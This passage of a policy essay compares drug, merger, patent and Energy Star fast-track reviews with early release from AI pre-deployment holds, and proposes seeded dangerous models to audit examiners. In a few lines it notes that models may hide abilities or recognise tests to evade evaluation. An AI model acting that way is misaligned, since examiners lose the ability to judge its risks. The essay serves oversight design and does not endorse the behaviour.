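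Warning counts are also hard to interpret because more warnings can mean better monitoring. Doshi considered whether this explained the BMJ study's result, with the FDA watching expedited drugs more closely and so finding more problems. He saw no particular reason to believe it, since priority review does not require extra monitoring. Commenting on the JAMA study in The Hospitalist, Dr Ross said the safety communications showed that the FDA was following new drugs well, but that the result for accelerated approval showed a potential danger to patients in persistently speeding up evaluation.

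AI incident counts will have the same problem. If more misuse is reported for a model that left its hold early, its examiners may have missed something, or the model may have more users and more researchers trying to break it. A fair comparison would match it with a model of similar ability and use, as Mostaghim and colleagues matched drugs by class.

### Weighing earlier treatment against later harm

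None of these studies counts the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. The demand for faster approvals came from people who were dying. Doshi recalled that AIDS activists stormed the FDA's headquarters in the late 1980s because they believed slow approvals were killing people.

Drugs with priority review seem to be better. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports a median gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years per patient, compared with 0.007 for drugs with standard review. A quality-adjusted life year is one year in full health, so these gains equal roughly 64 days and less than three days in full health.

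Whether faster approval is worth the added risk depends on how much the drug helps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30,000 people a year would take a new drug that saves the life of one in every 100. Approving it four months sooner saves 100 lives. Suppose also that the quicker review adds a 2 per cent chance of missing a side effect that kills one user in 200 and goes unnoticed for two years. The side effect would kill 300 people in that time, so the added risk amounts to six expected deaths, far fewer than the 100 lives saved. If the drug instead saves only one patient in 10,000, approving it four months sooner saves one life, which doesn't justify the same risk.

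Most of the harms found later also lead to something less drastic than a recall. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers 214 drugs for rare diseases, 83.6 per cent of which had gone through an expedited programme. After approval, 69.2 per cent of the 214 had a safety-related label change, but only eight gained a new boxed warning and none left the market permanently for safety reasons. A label change helps only future patients, though, and some earlier patients will already have been harmed.

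The public may be less keen on changing drug standards to speed up approval than patient campaigns suggest. In a Harvard/STAT poll of 1,006 American adults that Doshi cited, 58 per cent opposed such changes and 38 per cent favoured them.

For AI, whether faster clearance is worth the risk depends on the model being released. A month's delay to a model that would help hospitals repair their software would sacrifice real benefits, while a slightly cheaper version of an existing model is closer to the drug that saves one patient in 10,000. The people at risk also differ, since a patient who takes a new drug usually stands to gain from it and can decline it, while the victims of an AI-assisted break-in may never have used the model.

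### Overdue trials and the 2022 law

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before trials have confirmed its benefit, and many companies have completed those trials late. In September 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original planned completion date.

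Withdrawing a drug that fails can take years. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019, a large trial showed that it did not work. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the approval stood until April 2023.

Congress tightened the rules in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug receives accelerated approval. Companies must report on progress about every six months, and a company that fails to pursue the trial diligently breaks the law. The Act also sets out a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval.

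Cancer drugs account for more than 80 per cent of accelerated approvals, and most eventually gain full approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* follows 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had converted 33 to full approval, 11 had lost their accelerated approval, and 8 remained unresolved after at least four years. The FDA had also taken safety action after approval on 69 per cent of the 52, but the study does not compare them with cancer drugs approved the ordinary way. All 52 were approved before the 2022 law, so the study cannot show whether that law has helped.

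An AI agency might be tempted to make a similar bargain and release a model from its hold on the ninth day, on condition that the developer and the examiners finish the remaining tests by a later date. Once the model is earning money, the developer has little reason to hurry those tests. Judging by the drug rules, the tests should already be running when the hold ends, and an official should have the power to restrict the model quickly if it fails them or if they are unfinished by the deadline. This condition would suit only hosted models.

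### The national priority vouchers

The vouchers are the boldest attempt to shorten the review itself. When the FDA announced them in June 2025, it promised that drugs would still have to meet the usual approval standards. The ordinary review team makes its own recommendation and discusses it with a council of experts and senior officials, and then the relevant FDA centre decides.

By 12 November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. McGovern (2026) gave these figures in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, drawing on a Reuters report. Nine drugs remained in the programme, leaving one unaccounted for.

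The target of one to two months understates the work, because companies with vouchers submit parts of the application early and reviewers can begin before the official clock starts. In March, *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) noted questions about the speed that FDA commissioner Marty Makary was claiming for the voucher programme. In RAPS's *Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*, Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

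Critics also objected to how the FDA chose the drugs. In November 2025 the FDA said vouchers went to products whose makers had agreed to steps such as making them more affordable or moving manufacturing to the United States. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, reported that 10 of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

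Affordability is one of the programme's five published priorities, so a company that cut its prices could have qualified legitimately. But cutting prices also pleases the president, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company was chosen for meeting the condition or for pleasing him. An AI fast track that rewarded cooperation with the government would have the same flaw.

Low risk is not one of the five priorities. The other four programmes don't select for low risk either, because they all favour drugs that patients badly need. The drug record therefore can't show whether officials are good at picking out low-risk products for a lighter review, which early exit for low-risk models would require. It is more relevant to urgent safety patches, which also warrant faster review because waiting does harm.

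The programme may already be over. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, also reported that the FDA had quietly shelved it. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, although the Department of Health and Human Services says the pilot continues. Career scientists now set the timetable for the nine remaining drugs, and their makers can no longer count on a quick decision. Companies would have trouble planning releases around a pathway that depends on one official's support.

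It is also too soon to say whether the quick reviews were safe. The first voucher approval came on 9 December 2025, so none of the approvals was a year old at the start of December 2026. In Downing and colleagues' study, drugs that had a safety event had their first one a median of 4.2 years after approval.

### Expanded access and the 99 per cent pass rate

Under the FDA's expanded access program, seriously ill patients with no satisfactory alternative can ask to take an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. The Government Accountability Office counted nearly 5,800 requests from fiscal 2012 to 2015, and the FDA allowed 99 per cent of them. It typically answered emergency requests for a single patient within hours.

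Much of the screening takes place before a request reaches the FDA, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that the agency is rubber-stamping requests. A doctor has to judge that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and the company has to agree to supply the drug. Companies refuse some patients, and the FDA's figures count only the requests it receives.

The FDA's reviewers can also change a request instead of refusing it. Scott Gottlieb, then the agency's commissioner, told Congress in 2017 that they made changes in about a tenth of cases, such as to the dose or to how doctors would monitor the patient. If so, they changed around ten requests for every one they refused, and the pass rate leaves out most of the review's effect. About nine in ten requests were still approved unchanged, and the figures don't show how carefully reviewers considered them.

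In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some patients with life-threatening conditions take experimental drugs without asking the FDA. This makes it a kind of class exemption. The review's 99 per cent pass rate is an argument for such a law, because it makes the permission look like a formality. But an exemption also removes the corrections made during review, which would have helped a patient on too high a dose.

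A government could likewise clear every AI model it examines and still do useful work, if developers strengthen their safeguards during the review. This may have happened with GPT-5.6, though OpenAI has not described its changes.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Drug reviewers begin with results from years of human trials. When the FDA cuts its review target from 10 months to 6, the trials are no shorter, and reviewers read the results sooner. But cutting an AI model's hold from 30 days to nine may remove tests as well as waiting time, because examiners produce much of the evidence during the hold.

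Drugs also have a system for catching mistakes after approval. Doctors prescribe most of the riskier ones and can report what happens to their patients. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, the FDA required at least one post-approval study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012. The developer of a hosted model can keep logs of how people use it, but people use the model without an intermediary like a doctor, and those who misuse it try to hide it. Their victims may not know that an AI model was involved.

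AI models go out of use much faster than drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so a warning that takes four years to emerge still protects most of its eventual users. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 after five months. If researchers studying AI holds waited as long as Downing and colleagues did, they would be studying models that hardly anyone still used.

Researchers would instead have to look for signs that appear sooner, such as jailbreaks found in the first weeks after release, and pool them across many models to judge the reviewers. A limited preview could supply some of the missing evidence if trusted partners reported problems to examiners, as doctors report side effects to the FDA. Such reporting would work best for faults that appear in ordinary use, because government-vetted partners are unlikely to try the misuse that examiners worry about most.

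## How to tell real sorting from rubber-stamping

An office that clears most AI models early may be sorting them well, or it may be rubber-stamping, which means granting clearance routinely, without an examination that could have led to refusal. Readers can't tell which from the clearance rate. US merger agencies granted 78 per cent of requests for early termination between 2011 and 2020, and the FDA allowed 99 per cent of expanded access requests, but careful reviewers will also approve most cases if most are harmless.

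### Two offices with the same clearance rate

In an example with invented numbers, developers submit 200 releases a year, and a full 30-day review would catch four dangerous ones. An office introduces a seven-day screen that flags 90 per cent of the dangerous releases and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The office holds flagged releases for the full 30 days and clears the rest on the seventh day.

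In an average year the office clears about 157 releases early (79 per cent). Of these, 156.8 are harmless and 0.4 are dangerous, so the office lets a dangerous model through about once every two and a half years. Each release reaches the public 23 days sooner, which saves about 3,600 release-days a year.

A second office clears the same 79 per cent by drawing lots. It saves as many days and its annual statistics look identical, but on average it lets through about 3.1 of the four dangerous releases each year.

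A clean audit is weak evidence that an office is really sorting its cases. If senior examiners gave the full review to a random tenth of the early clearances, about 16 a year, they would expect to find 0.04 dangerous releases a year in the first office and 0.3 in the second. They would find none in about 96 per cent of years in the first office and 72 per cent in the second. If they held the models during the audit, they would also use up about 360 of the release-days saved.

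Audits find so little because dangerous releases are rare. An outside team could get around this by mixing 20 models it knows to be dangerous in with the real submissions. The first office would flag about 18 of them and the second about four. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, so a single round would be enough to show that the second office was choosing at random.

Twenty seeded models would give only a rough estimate of the screen's detection rate, however. If an office flagged 18 of 20, its true rate might be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. Random audits are still worth doing because they can reveal a danger that nobody thought to plant.

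### The gas-powered alarm clock

The Government Accountability Office tested Energy Star, the federal label for energy-efficient goods, in this way. Its report *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four bogus manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star approved 15, rejected two, and had not ruled on the other three when the investigation ended.

Energy Star approved a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also accepted a heat pump without questioning the claimed efficiency, which was higher than that of any certified product on Energy Star's own website.

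The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported in 2007 that there was no evidence Energy Star's self-certification worked. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* says the programme revamped its standards and certification after GAO's embarrassing results. Officials said that checks on products already in shops kept manufacturers honest, but GAO did not test those checks.

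Seeding an AI review would take more work than filling in forms. The testers would need a model that is actually dangerous, such as a reviewed model with weakened safeguards, one that its developer had decided not to release, or one that researchers had retrained to misbehave. Examiners would be suspicious of a powerful model from an unknown company, so an established developer would have to submit it under its own name. If the testers revealed each seed as soon as the examiners made their seven-day decision, 20 seeds would add a tenth to the screening work and no work to the full reviews.

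The result also depends on how hard the seeds are to spot. Examiners who catch 18 obvious seeds might still miss a model that hides an ability or recognises the test. The testers should include some difficult seeds and report those results separately.

### When early exit is worth the risk

Even a good screen misses some dangerous releases, so somebody has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Ending holds early is worthwhile if the total value of the days saved exceeds the total harm from dangerous releases that the screen misses but the full review would have caught.

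The first office saves about 3,600 release-days with 0.4 misses, so its early clearance is a net benefit if the average dangerous release does less harm than losing about 9,000 release-days. For the office that draws lots, the limit is about 1,150 release-days. Each early clearance by the first office gains 23 days and carries a one-in-390 chance that the model is dangerous.

The break-even harm depends on how much a day's earlier access is worth. If it is worth $100,000 to the developer and its customers together, the break-even harm is about $900 million, a little below the $1 billion in damage at which Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model. For a flagship worth $1 million a day, it would be $9 billion. A slightly cheaper variant of a model already on sale might be worth only $10,000 a day, which would make the break-even harm $90 million. Early exit for variants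 is therefore easy to justify only if they are also much less likely to be dangerous.

The answer depends heavily on how many dangerous releases the screen catches. In the first three rows of the table, the screen still flags 20 per cent of harmless releases.

| Dangerous releases flagged | Share of all releases cleared early | Dangerous releases missed per year | Break-even harm, in release-days |
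|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.6% | 0.4 | 9,000 |
| 75% | 78.9% | 1.0 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 79.2% | 1.6 | 2,300 |
| 21% (drawing lots) | 78.6% | 3.1 | 1,150 |

When the detection rate falls from 90 to 60 per cent, misses quadruple but the clearance rate rises by barely half a percentage point. Detection could fall without anyone changing the screen, for instance if newer models became better at recognising tests.

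Catastrophic harm makes the rule harder to use, because the average then depends on events that nobody has seen. Suppose 99 in 100 missed releases each do harm equal to 1,000 release-days, and the hundredth causes a disaster equal to 10 million. The average is about 101,000, more than eleven times the break-even figure, so early exit does more harm than good on average. But after ten years and four missed releases, there is a 96 per cent chance that no disaster has happened. In that case, officials would count 36,000 release-days saved against 4,000 lost, and would probably conclude that the policy was a success.

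Quick detection after release lowers the harm of a miss only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which is impossible with open weights. An unnecessary hold usually delays release by at most 23 days. Legislators could reasonably rule out early exit for open-weight releases near a dangerous threshold, regardless of the averages, and apply the break-even rule only to the rest. Delay can also do permanent harm if attackers exploit a flaw that the held model would have helped someone repair, but that is a better argument for giving defenders early access than for a general release.

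### How approval becomes routine

A screen that works in its first year can become less effective over time. Researchers or auditors have been able to see how this happens at patent offices, utility commissions and aviation regulators.

Workload is the best documented cause of rubber-stamping. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used data on 1.4 million US patent applications. The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application each time they move up a pay grade. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents, for example, gets 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so the researchers could compare the same examiners' work before and after promotions cut their hours.

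As examiners' time fell by about half, their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, the kind of rejection that takes the most work. Owners were less likely to renew the resulting patents, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests that the extra grants were weaker. Only the top promotions also free examiners from having a colleague check their decisions, which helped the researchers separate the effect of less time from the effect of less checking. The researchers had to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

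Patent law makes approval the default, since an examiner who can't state a ground for rejection must grant the patent. Approval is also the default when an AI hold runs out, and early termination grants it sooner. If the number of releases doubled but staffing stayed the same, examiners would probably find fewer problems and clear more models, and the rising clearance rate could look like growing efficiency.

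Fees can also encourage rubber-stamping. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2023) summarises the researchers' proposals, which include giving examiners more time, raising examination fees and ending the fees that the office collects only when it issues a patent. If AI developers pay for their own evaluations, as Anthropic's draft bill might allow, the evaluator should earn the same amount whether the model passes or fails.

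Applicants can put pressure on a regulator without bribes or threats to anyone's job. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a regulator who wants to do good work but also wants to look competent. The company knows more about its own costs than she does. It complains in public if she is too tough but keeps quiet if she is too generous. A regulator who doubts her own judgement therefore has a reason to be generous, because nobody will publicize that mistake.

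Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate US electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission ought to open a review and cut prices, but the utility has no reason to ask for one. Leaver's model predicted that commissioners with longer terms, who have less need to worry about their reputation, would open more of these reviews. If companies were buying commissioners' favour, longer terms should have led to fewer reviews.

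The data fitted the first prediction. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest, and made no difference where they were highest. An extra year in the term was also associated with household electricity bills about $20 a year lower. The study measured terms and reviews rather than complaints, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

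AI examiners would face the same lopsided blame. More than a hundred executives signed a letter when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the people a wrongly cleared model will harm next year don't know who they are. Blame can also make officials too cautious. If investigators traced a serious attack to a model cleared on the seventh day of its hold, the examiner who cleared it would be in trouble. Critics of the FDA have long argued that such fear slows drug approvals. The direction of the bias depends on which mistakes come to light, and misuse of an AI model is often hard to trace. Seeded tests would help because they give examiners a visible record of misses as well as delays.

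The last cause, reliance on the developer's own tests, contributed to the failures in certifying Boeing's 737 MAX 8, a new version of an existing airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated part of its certification work to a unit inside Boeing. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models, and there were concerns about undue pressure within the Boeing unit.

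An AI developer's tests will usually be more extensive than anything examiners can do in seven days, so examiners can't ignore them. But examiners can rerun a random sample of those tests and choose who does the independent checks. Energy Star required outside verification for only four of GAO's 20 products. The check worked for two of those four because the programme required a particular firm it had chosen. GAO got past another requirement by certifying that its own product met a safety standard.

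### The EU's simplified merger procedure

The European Union has run a fast track for mergers, with a power to recall cases, for more than 25 years. As in the United States, companies must notify regulators of large mergers and wait before completing them. *The 2023 Merger Simplification Package* (Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 90 per cent of notified deals raise no competition concerns, and that in 2000 the European Commission introduced a simplified procedure for the types of deal least likely to raise any.

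A merger between competitors normally qualifies for fast-track review if their combined market share is below 20 per cent under every plausible definition of the market. The companies fill in a shorter form, and officials skip the full survey of customers and rivals. Officials usually decide around the 16th working day, compared with the 25th for a deal that goes through ordinary review and is found harmless.

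Meeting the conditions does not guarantee this treatment. Under the 2023 notice, reproduced in Europalov's *Retningslinjer om forenklet prosedyre for fusjonskontroll* (2023), the Commission can investigate any deal, even one that fits a simplified category. Officials consider doing so when they see certain warning signs, such as a deal that would leave fewer than three competitors with more than 5 per cent of the market, or one that involves an important innovator. A similar list for AI holds might include a variant that scores no higher than its parent but can use a new tool.

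Officials have seldom moved a case from the simplified to the normal procedure after formal notification. The European Commission's 2021 evaluation counted 22 such switches from 2014 to 2020, about 1 per cent of 1,846 simplified cases. None led the Commission to intervene. Each year, companies and officials also resolved several cases before notification, when a switch is less disruptive.

The 22 switches could mean that the categories are so well drawn that even the doubtful cases are harmless, or that officials doubted the wrong cases. The evaluation also reported no substantiated complaints after simplified clearances and no court challenges to them. This is weak evidence that the clearances were harmless, because customers who pay slightly more after a merger rarely know why.

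A better argument in the evaluation is that the Commission kept intervening in 5 to 8 per cent of all mergers, even as the share handled under the simplified procedure grew from 59 per cent in 2007–2013 to 73 per cent in 2014–2020. If the wider fast track had let many harmful deals through, interventions should have become rarer, unless companies were also proposing more harmful deals. However, the Commission was assessing its own work.

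The European Commission used the simplified procedure for 88 per cent of its merger decisions in 2025, according to its *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026). It attached conditions to nine deals and prohibited none, and no company withdrew a deal during an in-depth investigation. The Commission therefore intervened in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, well below the range that its evaluation had cited as a good sign. Companies may have proposed few harmful deals that year, or the fast track may have grown too wide. Only a close review of some of the deals cleared on the fast track could show which explanation is right.

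Companies dislike the recall power because it makes planning harder. Macfarlanes' *EU Commission adopts merger control simplification package* (2023) notes that companies could not always predict when the Commission would return to the normal procedure, which is partly why the 2023 notice has a longer list of warning signs. White & Case's *European Commission trims merger procedures, leaving scope for a further trim* warns that broadly worded exceptions could undermine the presumption that simplified deals are harmless. An AI developer that had planned its launch for the eighth day would make the same complaint. Published triggers for a recall, such as an unexplained jump in a test score or a credible report from an outside researcher, would reduce the uncertainty.

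The European power applies before clearance. For a hosted AI model, a recall should also work after clearance, with the developer limiting access while examiners finish the full review.

### Rules that make careless clearance harder

The European procedure also offers a precedent for a minimum review period. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU merger control new measures aimed to reduce administrative burden* (2013) explains that simplified decisions come only after 15 of the 25 working days. During that time, national authorities can ask to take over a case and competitors can object. A similar rule would have prevented Energy Star from approving a monitor in half an hour.

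The break-even rule can help set the minimum. If the first office extended its screen from seven days to ten, it would lose about 480 release-days a year. If the extra tests raised detection from 90 to 95 per cent, it would miss 0.2 fewer dangerous releases a year, so the extension would be worthwhile if the harm from one dangerous release outweighs the loss of about 2,400 release-days. Extra days without extra tests would gain much less, so the minimum should specify the tests examiners must finish as well as the days they must wait.

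Requiring examiners to publish their reasons for approval would make approving as much work as refusing. Patent examiners must explain a rejection but can grant by default, so granting is easier when they are short of time. The European Commission publishes every merger notification and invites comments, which has helped it find cases unsuitable for simplified review, but it clears simplified deals without detailed reasoning. The FDA, which publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs, is a closer model. Besides dates and grounds, a notice of early termination for an AI model could describe in general terms what examiners tested, what they compared the model with and what doubts they had. Examiners could still use standard wording, but outsiders would notice if the same three sentences appeared in 150 notices a year.

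Around 2005, the US Patent Office began requiring a second examiner to confirm every decision to allow a business-method patent, according to IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012). Allowance rates in the units handling these patents still ranged from about 4 to 43 per cent. The units cover different subjects, so some variation is natural, but a second signature evidently doesn't guarantee consistency. Requiring one only for approvals also pushes decisions towards refusal.

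For AI, the benefit of a second examiner would depend on how independently they worked. Someone who caught half of the dangerous models the first examiner missed would cut the misses in the example from 0.4 to 0.2 a year. But two people who read the same summary of the same tests will mostly miss the same models, so the second examiner should see the raw results and run at least one test of their own choosing.

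A cap on early clearances is harder to defend, and neither US nor EU merger control has one. If the first office could clear only 100 releases early and chose them at random from the 157 that passed, its misses would fall to 0.25 a year and its savings to 2,300 release-days. Because both fall by the same proportion, the break-even harm stays at about 9,000. A cap improves the trade-off only if examiners can rank the releases that pass and clear the safest first. It would limit the damage if the screen were no better than chance, since the office would miss two dangerous releases a year instead of 3.1. But it would also delay some harmless models just because the limit had been reached, and developers would compete for the remaining places. It might be better to use the number as an alarm, with an unusually high clearance rate triggering a new round of seeded tests.

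Legislators could set the fast track to expire unless they renew it. The 1992 law that lets the FDA charge drug companies for reviews works this way, with a new vote needed every five years. Congress has renewed it each time, and the agency depends on the fees, which makes refusal difficult, so renewal can become as routine as the approvals it is meant to check. The European merger procedure has no expiry date, and its revisions in 2013 and 2023 both widened it. The Commission began evaluating the 2013 changes in 2016 and published the results in 2021.

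Five years is far too long for AI, where a screen designed for one generation of models may fail on the next. A fast track could instead lapse after a year unless the office published its results on fresh seeded models, including difficult ones, and the detection rate still passed the break-even test. If it lapsed, new releases would go back to the full hold until the office had a working screen.
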